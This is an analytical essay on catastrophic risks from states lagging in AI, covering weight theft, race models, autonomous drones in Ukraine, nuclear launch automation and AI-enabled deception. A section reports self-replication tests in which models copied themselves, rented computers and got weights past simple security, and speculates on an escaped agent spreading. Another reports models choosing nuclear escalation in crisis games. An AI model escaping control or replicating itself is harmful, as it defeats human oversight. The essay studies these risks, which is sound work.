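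The three states may have little reason to distill Claude themselves. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish open-weight models, so anything they learn from Claude can end up in a model that a Russian or North Korean user can download for free. If distillation is an important reason why open models lag so little, stopping Chinese companies from doing it would slow these states more than blocking their own attempts would.

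### Which attackers to defend against

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep both weights and chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. Hendrycks has called security against the strongest states daunting and arguably much less crucial than protection from insiders and non-state attackers, which he puts at SL3 or SL4. He argues that powerful states can deter one another, whereas terrorists are much harder to deter. He also thinks that securing weights against the strongest states would slow American developers considerably, partly because many of their researchers have family in rival countries or could not get a security clearance.

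*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5). RAND had concluded in 2024 that this level of security, SL5, was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures could stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

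The case for SL5 is that the most capable thieves could do the most with a stolen model, and that a copy held by a foreign intelligence service may spread further. The US National Security Agency lost control of the tool behind WannaCry, and a Russian or Chinese agency could lose a stolen model in the same way. A few companies can't easily adopt SL5 by themselves, though. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* accepts that only SL5 would give assurance against theft, but advises even a safety-minded company not to adopt it alone, partly because less careful competitors would keep rushing ahead.

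For Iran and North Korea, this dispute matters less than the difference between SL3 and SL4. Hendrycks treats the two levels almost as one goal, but SL3 is designed to stop criminals and insiders, and North Korea's best hackers are probably more capable than either. A government that wanted to keep weights from small hostile states would have to require SL4. Russia is the only one of the three that might justify SL5, and only if it made stealing a model one of its highest intelligence priorities.

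## Careless development and deployment by states that are behind

One worry is that a state that is behind will skimp on safety while building its own AI, in order to catch up. Another is that it will use models it has downloaded, copied or stolen without proper testing or supervision. Only a state close enough to the leaders to compete with them can do much harm through careless development, but any state that can download a model can deploy it carelessly.

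### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Their model has four quantities besides the number of teams, *n*:

- *c*, a team's capability, which lies somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*;
- *s*, the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety);
- *e*, enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster);
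- *Δ*, the leader's capability minus the runner-up's.

Precautions slow a team down, so a team with capability *c* and precautions *s* scores *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals.

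Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore holds back as long as:

**s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e**

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead *Δ* is at least *e*.

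In a race between three teams with capabilities of 2.0, 1.7 and 0.4, and enmity of 0.5, the leader is 0.3 ahead, so its safety is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. The leader's score is its capability minus its safety, or 1.4, while the weakest team would score only 0.4 even with no precautions. Removing the weakest team, or doubling its capability, would therefore leave the risk at 40%. Widening the gap between the top two teams from 0.3 to 0.4 would halve the risk to 20%.

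So with full information, a state that is far behind has no effect, even if it is extremely hostile. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity, and they exclude enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. But no team can give up more than one unit of safety, so a team more than one unit behind in capability cannot win, however much it hates the leader. A very hostile rival would matter if it were closer. In the example, a third team with an enmity of 1 and a capability of 1.5 would lower the leader's safety from 0.6 to 0.5.

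The units don't correspond to anything measurable. Still, Russia probably couldn't make up for its shortage of chips by skipping safety tests.

### Secret capabilities and additional teams

The result changes if each team knows only its own capability. A team then chooses:

**s = c ÷ (e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1**

With enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 1.2 would choose a safety level of 0.8 against one rival and 0.6 against two. The second rival lowers safety even if it turns out to be hopelessly weak, because nobody knows that in advance. A state that is far behind could therefore make the leaders less careful if they thought it might be hiding a strong programme, though a frontier cluster would be difficult to hide.

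The table gives the average risk of disaster from the paper's formulas, with a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 19% | 25% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 32% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capabilities are private and skill counts for much more than cutting corners. With a maximum capability of 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

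The model draws every team's capability from the same range, so a third team is often the leader or the runner-up. Outsiders already know that Russia is neither, so the rise from 23% to 32% doesn't measure the effect of adding Russia.

Later models give similar results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance, and the danger depends on how far the more capable firm has moved beyond a rising safety threshold. A firm that stays behind does not directly add to that danger. But according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews this research, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

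The 2013 model's most serious omission, for judging states that are far behind, is what happens after the first team wins. The race ends there, and only the winner's precautions count. If the leaders built a dangerous kind of AI safely and a careless government built its own version two and a half years later, the model would show no disaster. The danger from that later version would depend on what the leaders had done in the meantime.

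### Rulers with little left to lose

All the teams in the model fear a disaster equally, but a ruler who is about to lose power may fear it less. Political scientists call it "gambling for resurrection" when a leader takes a bet that is terrible for the country because it offers some chance of personal survival. Germany's leaders gambled this way in early 1917, when they resumed unrestricted submarine warfare. They expected it to bring the United States into the war but hoped to starve Britain into surrender first.

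Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler has a 10% chance of staying in power if he is cautious. Rushing an untested AI system into use would raise this to 25% but carry a 5% chance of catastrophe. A ruler who cared only about staying in power would rush the system into use.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence about ordinary people. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more right away, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

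That finding is fragile, because it comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their preregistered predictions failed. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor people's general attitude to risk affected how often they chose the unsafe option. In the two fullest statistical models, the effect of race position was significant in one (p = 0.048) and not in the other (p = 0.113). The opponent's previous choice was a more consistent predictor. The players who fell behind also trailed a single rival by only a few steps and could still catch up, so they are more like the second-placed AI company than like Russia.

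A losing government is more likely to gamble with weapons it already has, because skipping safety tests will not give it a frontier model. Iran's government was under extreme pressure in 2026, after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader. It fought with massed missiles and drones, naval mines and small boats. Its commanders had promoted AI-enhanced missiles for years, but Recorded Future found that wartime announcements of missile attacks did not mention AI. Iran may have preferred weapons it trusted, or it may have had no working AI missiles.

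### What the three states have deployed

There is much better evidence of hasty deployment, most of it from Russia's war in Ukraine. CSIS, the think tank that examined the parts in Russian drones, concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U, and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. The V2U is a small attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. Software on a small Nvidia computer searches for targets and selects them. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in mid-2025 had mobile-phone modems, which an operator could have used to intervene, but those it recovered in October and November had no communications equipment.

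A drone strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows what can go wrong. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, operators sent the drone towards a petrol station and let its software choose the exact target. The software was probably looking for propane tanks, but the drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building and killed three civilians. Ukrainian specialists, who are not neutral, based this account partly on code and images from an unencrypted computer module. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, says only that the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings are confirmed.

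Russia is using automatic target recognition before it works reliably. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), the military analyst Rob Lee says the technology still makes a significant number of errors. Russia nonetheless plans to put AI into more of its long-range drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027.

States that aren't revisionist also have this technology and face pressure to use it. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, which gives both sides a reason to use drones that can operate without one. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Hornet drones also find and track targets by themselves after launch. *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (Salon, 2026) adds that drones with such functions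 seem to be a small percentage of the millions both sides have used.

Less is known about Russia's use of language models. CSIS reports that Russian developers adapt open models, including Meta's Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military applications, but it does not describe how they test the adapted models. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that the armed forces are adopting software for particular tasks and no longer prioritize a single automated command system. This probably limits the damage one faulty model could do.

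The evidence for North Korea is mainly announcements. Kim Jong Un has called for "absolute superiority" in drones and ordered engineers to build AI into new weapons. Gândul's *Schimbare majoră de strategie la Phenian* doubts that the country can get the high-performance chips for advanced stealth drones with AI. But crude autonomy requires much less advanced hardware. The Nvidia module in the Russian drones costs a few hundred dollars, and Russia gets it through intermediaries although Nvidia doesn't sell it there.

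Recorded Future found no public report between 28 February and 1 June 2026 of AI components in the wreckage of Iranian drones, although Russia may have supplied Iran with some AI-capable drones. Iran's domestic use of AI is better documented. Leaked company records indicate that since 2019 Iranian security bodies have used FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system that can map whom a person meets. The authorities very likely used it when they violently suppressed protests in January 2026.

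### Whether an escaped model could spread

A drone that picks the wrong target kills people nearby, but a language model with network access could do damage much further away if it could copy itself to other machines and keep running.

Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that two open models, from Meta and Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The researchers had told the models to do this and given them the tools, and nobody was trying to stop them. AISI's RepliBench tests, published in 2025, divided self-replication into 20 types of task. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts at 15 of them. The models could rent computers and get weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible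 threat of self-replication.

Those models are now old, and Kimi K3 has since completed the simulated network attack described earlier. The older results are best read as a minimum for what open models can do today. None of these tests shows that a model could survive for long while people tried to remove it.

Size also makes it harder for the most capable models to copy themselves and keep running. Kimi K3's compressed weights would take about three hours to copy over a fast connection (one gigabit per second), and each copy needs about 18 H100s to run. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the copy would have to earn or steal about $26,000 a month, or run undetected on somebody else's chips. A model with 14 billion parameters would copy itself in about a minute and run on a gaming card, but it would be far worse at hacking.

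A state hacking unit could supply much of what an escaped model lacks. North Korea's hackers, for example, have money, servers and practice at passing identity checks. If such a unit told an agent to break into networks and keep its access, but failed to enforce limits on where it went, the agent would start with instructions and resources that suit uncontrolled spread. Leading American developers have failed to enforce similar limits.

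The WannaCry worm quickly stopped spreading because a security researcher registered a web address that its code checked before running. An agent that rewrote its own tools might have no such fixed weakness, so a bad outcome with today's open models might resemble NotPetya, with more damage and a longer clean-up. That would be far worse than a local accident, but well short of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. To cause a permanent loss of control, the model would have to outlast a response by governments and companies with better models and vastly more chips. Criminals could make the same mistake with the same download, so Russia, Iran and North Korea add only part of this risk.

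### Whether autocrats would be more careful

Autocrats have their own reasons to keep AI under control, since a system that ignores instructions threatens them too. In November 2025 Vladimir Putin insisted that Russia's public administration, security services and defence use only domestically developed AI. Three months later he created a commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB. Iran kept its internet shut down for 88 days from January 2026. A government willing to do that could also cut off an escaped model, if officials noticed it in time and told their superiors.

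Political control of AI does not guarantee technical safety. A draft Russian law of March 2026 would give the security services a role in certifying civilian AI and make "traditional values" a regulatory principle. Checks for loyalty and foreign influence might not reveal that an agent exceeds its instructions. The draft also exempts defence and security uses, where a failure could do the most harm.

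Russian weapons development is less centralised than this defence of autocrats assumes. Volunteers and civilian engineers built the first Molniya attack drones in garage workshops, and the state financed mass production after the drones had proved effective in combat. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, has said he is fully satisfied with this decentralisation. The approach produces useful weapons quickly, but much of the early testing happens in combat.

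Secrecy can also keep warnings from the people who need them. Soviet specialists learned in 1983 that inserting the control rods in a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly increase its power. The operators at Chernobyl had still not received a proper warning when they pressed the shutdown button in 1986. A ruler who wants to keep control will probably be more careful with AI that could be turned on him, or that could launch his nuclear weapons, than with cheap drones or a hacking unit's AI agents.

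## Automating nuclear launch decisions in weaker nuclear powers

A ruler who keeps AI away from his nuclear weapons may still worry that an enemy will kill him before he can order a launch. Automatic retaliation might seem to solve that problem. It doesn't need frontier AI, so a state far behind in AI could build it.

### Why weak nuclear powers have the stronger motive

A state has a second-strike capability if it could suffer a nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage in return, so that its enemies gain nothing by striking first. It can lose this capability if an attack destroys its weapons, or through decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts them off before they can order retaliation.

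Britain can retaliate slowly because it keeps a missile submarine hidden at sea. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling the submarines' commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. A state that keeps a few missiles at bases its enemies can find might have only minutes to decide whether to launch them before an attack destroys them.

The argument that such a state gains most from automation goes like this:

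1. The state has few weapons, or an enemy could find and destroy most of them.
2. It would have little warning of an attack.
3. Its leaders might therefore die or lose contact with their forces before they had decided anything.
4. Automatic launch, or launch by officers with advance permission, would make retaliation more certain.
5. The state will therefore accept a greater risk of accidental launch than a more secure state would.

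The central claim of *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) is that the less a country trusts its ability to retaliate, the more attractive it will find automation. The paper connects this to the "always-never dilemma", which is that nuclear forces must always be ready to launch on order and must never launch without one, and no design can fully guarantee both. A government that fears decapitation will care more about always being ready to launch. But this is only a tendency, and the paper expects most nuclear-armed states to avoid automating warning and command much further, because their officials know about past false alarms.

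North Korea fits the argument well because its arsenal is small and it has no known early-warning satellites. Russia fits less well because it has thousands of warheads, some on submarines and mobile launchers. Its leaders still fear that American missile defences and precision weapons could together neutralise their deterrent. President Putin has presented Poseidon, an unmanned nuclear torpedo, as a response to those defences. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it can choose its own targets.

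Other countries' AI could strengthen the motive to automate. Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a RAND paper, considers AI that helps a military find and track its enemy's missiles. If Kim Jong Un believed, rightly or wrongly, that American AI could find his mobile launchers, he would have more reason to arrange for a very fast launch. In that case, being behind in AI would make North Korea more dangerous.

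### What a government could automate

Nuclear "automation" can mean several arrangements, which differ in who makes the decision to launch.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | Who decides to launch | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Combines information and suggests a judgement | The leader | The Soviet VRYAN program |
| Automated warning | Detects signs of an attack and raises an alarm | The leader, advised by officers | Soviet early-warning satellites |
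| Pre-delegation | Possibly nothing | Officers, under conditions the leader set in advance | American commanders in the late 1950s |
| Automatic launch | Detects an attack and fires | Nobody at the time | None confirmed |

Decision support can be dangerous even when it controls no weapons. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' fears, and VRYAN's assessments then reinforced those fears. In 1983, Moscow allegedly put forces on higher alert because it suspected that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, was cover for a real attack.

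People can also defer to a machine that is wrong, a habit known as automation bias. During the Iraq war in 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing but trusted the system's incorrect signals. Army investigators found a culture of unquestioning trust in the system throughout the Patriot community.

### The Soviet "dead hand"

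The Soviet system known as Perimeter is the best-documented attempt to automate retaliation. Horowitz and colleagues describe it from interviews with former Soviet officers, whose accounts differ in detail. It was supposed to work as follows:

1. The military would activate the system in a crisis.
2. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
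3. If they detected one, the system would check its communications with the General Staff.
4. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, somewhere between about 15 minutes and an hour, the system would transfer launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers would launch rockets that broadcast launch codes to the missile silos as they flew over the country.

On this account, Perimeter combined an automatic trigger with pre-delegation, and people still made the final decision. Some former officials said the Soviet Union studied such a system but never deployed it. Others said it was active but were vague about how much was automatic. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter still existed.

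Moscow did not tell the Americans about Perimeter, so the system could hardly have deterred them. Former officers said its purpose was to calm Soviet leaders. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. So automation might lower the risk of war by letting leaders wait, provided the system does not fail.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter with the technology of its day, which suggests that a state today would not need advanced AI to build a similar system. Perimeter also complicates the argument about weak states, because the Soviet Union had one of the two largest arsenals in the world. Its leaders still feared decapitation, partly because American missiles in West Germany could have reached Soviet territory in minutes. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate may therefore matter more than the number of weapons in a state's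 decision to automate.

### North Korea's law and constitution

North Korea adopted a law on its nuclear forces in September 2022. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons, but if an attack endangers his command and control, the law requires a strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. A Reuters analysis in Lincoln Daily News, *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, links this clause to Kim's fear of a decapitation strike.

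North Korea then amended its constitution in March 2026. *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* (Bulin) describes a new Article 89, which confirms Kim's command and lets him delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the Nuclear Forces Command, whose members he appoints. North Korea published the full text in November. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) says the text confirmed earlier reports that the amendments strengthened Kim's authority.

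The constitutional change that Bulin describes concerns delegation, though some press reports went further. Financial Express' *What is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response* reports that the constitution now requires an automatic strike if an enemy kills Kim. But the clause it quotes comes from the nuclear forces law and closely matches the 2022 wording.

Several reports tie the amendments to the killing of Iran's supreme leader on 28 February 2026, and the historian Andrei Lankov called Iran "the wake-up call". The killing may explain why North Korea wrote delegation into its constitution a few weeks later, but it cannot explain the "automatic" clause, which is more than three years older. Lankov also said the policy might already have existed unofficially.

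None of the reported passages mentions AI or a machine that launches missiles. "Automatically" could mean that officers follow existing orders without asking again, which would be pre-delegation. Pre-delegation would also be more practical for a country with poor early warning, since an automatic system needs reliable sensors. North Korea's exercises are evidence of trained people rather than automation. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, reports that the country regularly practises tactical nuclear strikes, and he thinks these exercises show skill in nuclear command and in authenticating orders.

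The condition for launch is more worrying than the word "automatically", because an attack has only to put the command system "in danger". A conventional strike on a headquarters, or a false report of one, might be enough. The clause may also be partly a bluff. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a government cannot easily prove to an enemy that it has automated its forces, because the automation is in software. A published law gives Kim some of the deterrent effect whether or not he has built an automated system.

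### Pakistan

Pakistan is not one of the revisionist states considered here, but it is a useful test because it and its stronger neighbour, India, could hit each other with missiles within minutes. It has around 170 warheads by most estimates, and it has not ruled out using them first. It has also developed Nasr, a short-range missile meant to stop an Indian ground offensive.

Pakistani officials say that a central body, the National Command Authority, controls all these weapons. Outside analysts have long suspected that Pakistan would have to delegate authority over short-range missiles in a war, because units near the front could lose contact with headquarters. There is no public evidence that Pakistan has automated launch decisions or uses AI to make them. So the case partly supports the worry about pre-delegation, but not the one about automatic launch.

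In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that came down about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. Pakistan tracked the missile and did not retaliate. A system programmed to retaliate against any incoming missile would have done so.

### How often an alarm would be real

Even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack comes on one day in 100,000. A detector never misses an attack, but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, it will report one real attack and about ten imaginary ones, so:

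**chance that an alarm is real = 1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%, or 1 in 11**

A system that launched on every alarm would start a war by mistake about once every 27 years.

| Situation | Days with an attack | Days with a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| A more sensitive detector | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| A severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
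| A crisis that also confuses the detector | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

A government that fears missing an attack will want a more sensitive detector. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missed attacks, while American officials worry more about false alarms. In a severe crisis, the same alarm is much more likely to be real, unless the crisis also causes more false alarms. Unusual troop movements or jamming could cause them, and an outsider might also try to deceive the sensors.

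Requiring two separate detectors to agree would make false alarms much rarer. If their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm on only one day in 100 million, and 99.9% of joint alarms would be real. But if just 1% of false alarms had a cause that affected both detectors, only 91% of joint alarms would be real. According to the officers, Perimeter waited for signs of nuclear explosions, which are much harder to mistake than signs of a launch.

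In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The warning system gave the alert its highest confidence level and displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike". Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction to his superiors. He was right, and the satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that he would have been under less pressure if the screen had shown only that the sensors had detected a "flash".

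Better AI might reduce the error rate, for example by comparing many sources of data quickly. But nobody can train it on real examples of a surprise nuclear attack, because none exist. A learning system could at best flag behaviour as unusual, and a country preparing to strike may look much like one preparing to defend itself. Years of good performance in peacetime could also make officers trust the system too much in a crisis, even though nobody has tested it in one.

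### Coups and old technology

One objection is that autocrats are especially unlikely to give up control of nuclear weapons, because a ruler who fears a coup will not want generals to be able to launch without him. This is a good reason to expect little pre-delegation, and Kim's choice to delegate only to people he appoints is consistent with it. But Horowitz and colleagues note that fear of a coup could also favour automation, because a small group of trusted people could then control the whole force. The system's engineers could still conspire against the ruler.

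A more serious objection when judging AI risk is that frontier AI adds little to any of this. When Horowitz and colleagues write about automated nuclear systems, they mostly mean older software that follows rules written by people. Sensors, a timer and a list of conditions would be enough to build a crude automatic launch system. If North Korea built one, almost all the resulting danger would count as added risk, but restricting its access to chips or models would hardly reduce that danger.

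AI might matter more as an adviser to leaders than as a system that launches weapons itself. According to RAND's summary of the Geist and Lohn paper, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), AI-controlled doomsday machines are unlikely, and the greater hazard is that AI will encourage people to take enormous risks. A government could set up an AI adviser much more easily than an automatic launch system, since it could download a language model and ask it what to do.

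### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave as leaders in a nuclear crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

The players led two fictional nuclear superpowers in disputes over matters such as territory, resources and a regime's survival. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

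Nuclear escalation was common:

- At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games.
- 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack.
- All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into it twice.
- No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing.

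GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A government that had tested the model only without deadlines would therefore have greatly underestimated how often it used these weapons under time pressure. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike.

These rates don't predict what would happen in a real crisis. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", and the games had winners, which gave the models a reason to fight. Some instructions told them that an opportunity might not come again. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other differences between scenarios could explain part of the deadlines' apparent effect. No people played the same games for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national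 security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Newer models may behave differently.

The models also had full authority, and Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But a model equally reluctant to concede could still do harm as an adviser, because it would give the leader a list of options that never included retreat. The risk would be greatest for a ruler whose human advisers are afraid to recommend retreat, since nobody would correct the model.

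### Pledges of human control

The United States, Britain and France jointly pledged in 2022 to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle for the United States and China. Neither statement covers Russia, North Korea or Pakistan.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first on AI in nuclear command. The resolution demands that, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States.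 *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, calls it unsurprising that no nuclear weapons state supported the resolution.

North Korea's and Russia's votes against the UN resolution are weak evidence that they plan to automate launch decisions, because three of the governments that had already promised human control also voted against it. The resolution would not bind any of them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the resolution also encourages states to study the dangers together, which may be its more practical effect.

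A pledge of human control would also not change most of the arrangements described above. Perimeter's duty officers were human, and so are the members of Kim's Nuclear Forces Command. Both could launch without the ruler and still comply with a rule that a person must decide. SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) considers technical and organisational measures alongside policy ones. The crews in the Patriot shootings were in control, but nobody had trained them to doubt the machine, which shows why a policy alone is not enough. Such training doesn't require a treaty, and North Korea could adopt it without disclosing it.

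## Provoking a war between others by AI-enabled deception

Requiring a human to decide on nuclear use gives little protection if somebody has deceived that human. The deceiver could be a third state that is too weak to win a war of its own and tries to make two stronger states fight each other, which strategists call catalytic escalation. If this worked, a state far behind in AI could help cause a much larger catastrophe than its own forces could.

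### The original idea

In the late 1950s, American strategists worried that a small nuclear power would start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Hayes (2018), in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, says they mostly had China in mind. Several writers, including Arthur Burns in a 1959 Princeton monograph, thought a minor power might be tempted to set off a war that would ruin both superpowers and leave the minor power itself more or less unharmed.

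Kobe (1962), in *A theory of catalytic war*, considered a case where a third party attacks one nuclear power and the victim blames another, leading to retaliation and counter-retaliation. Kobe drew up tables for each country covering suspicion, retaliation, destruction, casualties and the value of such a war to whoever started it. A plotter would need to know all of these, starting with whom the victim would suspect.

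Kahn (1960), an American nuclear strategist, suggested a much wider definition that covers any use of military or diplomatic power to draw larger nations into a war or to widen one. He included the First World War because Serbia and Austria set it off. His definition does not require deception, but the version that matters for AI does. Several similar terms are easy to confuse with that version.

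| Term | What happens | Who intends it |
|---|---|---|
| Catalytic escalation | A third party causes or deepens a war between two others | The third party |
| Accidental war | A technical fault, a mistake or an unauthorised act starts a war | Nobody in authority |
| Inadvertent escalation | One side takes a step it considers limited, and the other sees it as the start of something worse | Nobody intends the larger war |
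| False-flag attack | An attacker makes its attack look like somebody else's | The attacker, who may only want to avoid blame |
| Catalytic posture | A state threatens to reveal or use its own nuclear weapons so that a protector will step in | The state that wants help |

The last term comes from the political scientist Vipin Narang. South Africa's white government, for example, planned to reveal its secret nuclear bombs if it was losing a war, hoping the United States would intervene. The Americans would have known who was pressuring them, whereas a state attempting catalytic escalation usually has to hide its role.

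### How AI could make it easier

Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that many people dismissed the Cold War idea as unworkable but that new technology makes it more plausible. His argument amounts to a chain of five conditions:

1. A third party wants two nuclear-armed states to fight.
2. It produces a deception that their leaders find believable.
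3. The two states are already in a crisis, so each expects the worst of the other.
4. The leaders think they have very little time.
5. One of them acts before anyone corrects the deception.

AI helps most with the second condition. Johnson describes four invented scenarios. In one, hired hackers plant a faked video in a country's intelligence systems, showing foreign generals planning a first strike against it. In another, false satellite images and location data on social media suggest that a state is moving its mobile missile launchers. In a third, each side blames the other for a cyberattack. In the last, insurgents fly a swarm of small drones so advanced that the victim assumes a rival state is preparing to attack.

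Johnson assumes that these operations are technically possible or soon will be. That was a fair assumption for faked speech even in 2021, since thieves had used voice-mimicking software against a British energy company two years earlier. It is less certain for intrusions into nuclear command systems. Johnson concedes that these would take reconnaissance, rehearsal and detailed knowledge of the target's backups, which puts them beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make them easier.

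AI has little effect on whether two states are in a crisis, but an instigator can prepare a fake and wait for a crisis. According to open sources that Johnson cites, officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of an attack. He thinks AI could make this harder by overwhelming decision-makers with data they cannot verify.

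On the fifth condition, Johnson expects software that detects fakes to lag behind software that makes them. He quotes an estimate by the computer scientist Hany Farid that 100 to 1,000 times more people work on manipulating content than on detecting manipulation. Better detection might not be enough, because people tend to believe a fake that fits what they already think, even if it is easy to debunk.

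### Who would want such a war

When the instigator is a state, motive is the least plausible part of this scenario. Kahn thought the risks to an instigator were so great that it was hard to believe any government would take them. Fred Iklé, another strategist of the period, argued that discovery would almost guarantee the instigator's destruction. According to Hayes, American fear of a Chinese plot faded in the 1960s, once it was clear that both superpowers could retaliate overwhelmingly against China.

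Kahn thought a different motive was much more likely. A desperate country might believe that only a wider war could save it. His example was an India that was losing to China and would use any available method to get the United States to strike China.

Iran came closest to this position in 2026, when the United States and Israel were bombing it. A crisis between the United States and China would have drawn American forces away. But Iran has no nuclear weapons to deter punishment, and its enemies had already shown that they were willing to kill its leaders.

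If North Korea were losing a war against the United States, it might want China to join. Asking for help under their 1961 treaty, which obliges China to defend North Korea against attack, would be simpler than deception. Deceiving China would make sense only if China refused to help, and it would risk North Korea's main source of food, fuel and technology.

Russia would suffer badly in a nuclear war between the United States and China, even if neither aimed a missile at it. But it could gain from a confrontation over Taiwan that diverted American weapons from Ukraine. The most realistic danger from a state may be that it provokes a crisis without wanting a war and misjudges where the others will stop.

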